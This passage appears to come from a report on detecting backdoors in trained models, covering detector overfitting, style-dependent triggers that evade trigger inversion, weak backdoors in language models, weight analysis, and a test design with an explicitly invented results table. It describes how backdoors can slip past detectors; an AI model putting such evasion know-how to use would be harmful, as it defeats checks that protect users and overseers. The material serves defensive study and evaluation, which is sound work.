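These are strong results on the programme's own test sets, but Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round. The detectors were often robust to new model designs and data sources but very sensitive to training settings. Trigger inversion assumes the trigger has a consistent effect on the model's internal features, and a style-dependent patch may not have one. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

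A theoretical analysis in the report explains why a backdoor that works in fewer styles could be harder to find. It gives an upper limit on the statistical distance d between the normal task and the backdoored one:

d ≤ β · Pr(B) / Z

Pr(B) is the share of normal inputs on which adding the trigger would work, β measures how over-represented triggered inputs are, and Z is a normalising constant. If a backdoor works on a tenth as many inputs and little else changes, this limit falls to roughly a tenth of its value. The limit does not predict how well any particular detector will do.

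Experiments with weak backdoors used only language models and gave mixed results. For question-answering models, the programme's evaluators ran existing detectors on backdoors that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for producing the attacker's answer, instead of above 0.75. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For larger language models, four detectors with a perfect AUC on the original test varied widely on weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing. The second test had only 12 backdoored models, and "weak" meant an attack success rate below 95%, so some of the triggers may still have worked most of the time.

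Weight analysis, the programme's other main approach, looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. It does not run pictures through the model, so the defender does not have to choose a style. But it usually needs many clean and backdoored models for comparison, becomes less effective on large models and does not reveal the trigger. If all the comparison backdoors were learned from photographs, it might still miss one learned from paintings.

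### Testing with three separate styles

A sound test should independently vary the style of the poisoned pictures, the defender's pictures and the pictures the finished model receives. With two styles, photographs and paintings, this gives eight combinations. The table shows invented results for a single patch. Each attack success rate (ASR) is the rate at which the attacker's output appears with the patch minus the rate at which it appears without the patch.

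| Poisoned pictures | Defender's pictures | ASR on photographs | ASR on paintings | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 98% | 60% | 95% |
| Photographs | Paintings | 98% | 60% | 70% |
| Paintings | Photographs | 7% | 97% | 20% |
| Paintings | Paintings | 7% | 97% | 94% |

In this example, a defender who has only photographs would miss 80% of the models with a backdoor learned from paintings, because the patch almost always works on paintings but rarely works on photographs. The average detection rate over all four rows is about 70%, so reporting only the average would hide this failure.

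The experimenter should use matched pairs of pictures and paste the patch after restyling, so that neither the subject nor the trigger changes. Clean models need the same tests, because a detector may raise more false alarms with paintings. The experimenter should also repeat training several times for each combination and record how many pictures each ASR is based on. If the patch fails on all 50 test pictures, the true ASR could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out an ASR above 1% takes about 300 pictures without a success.
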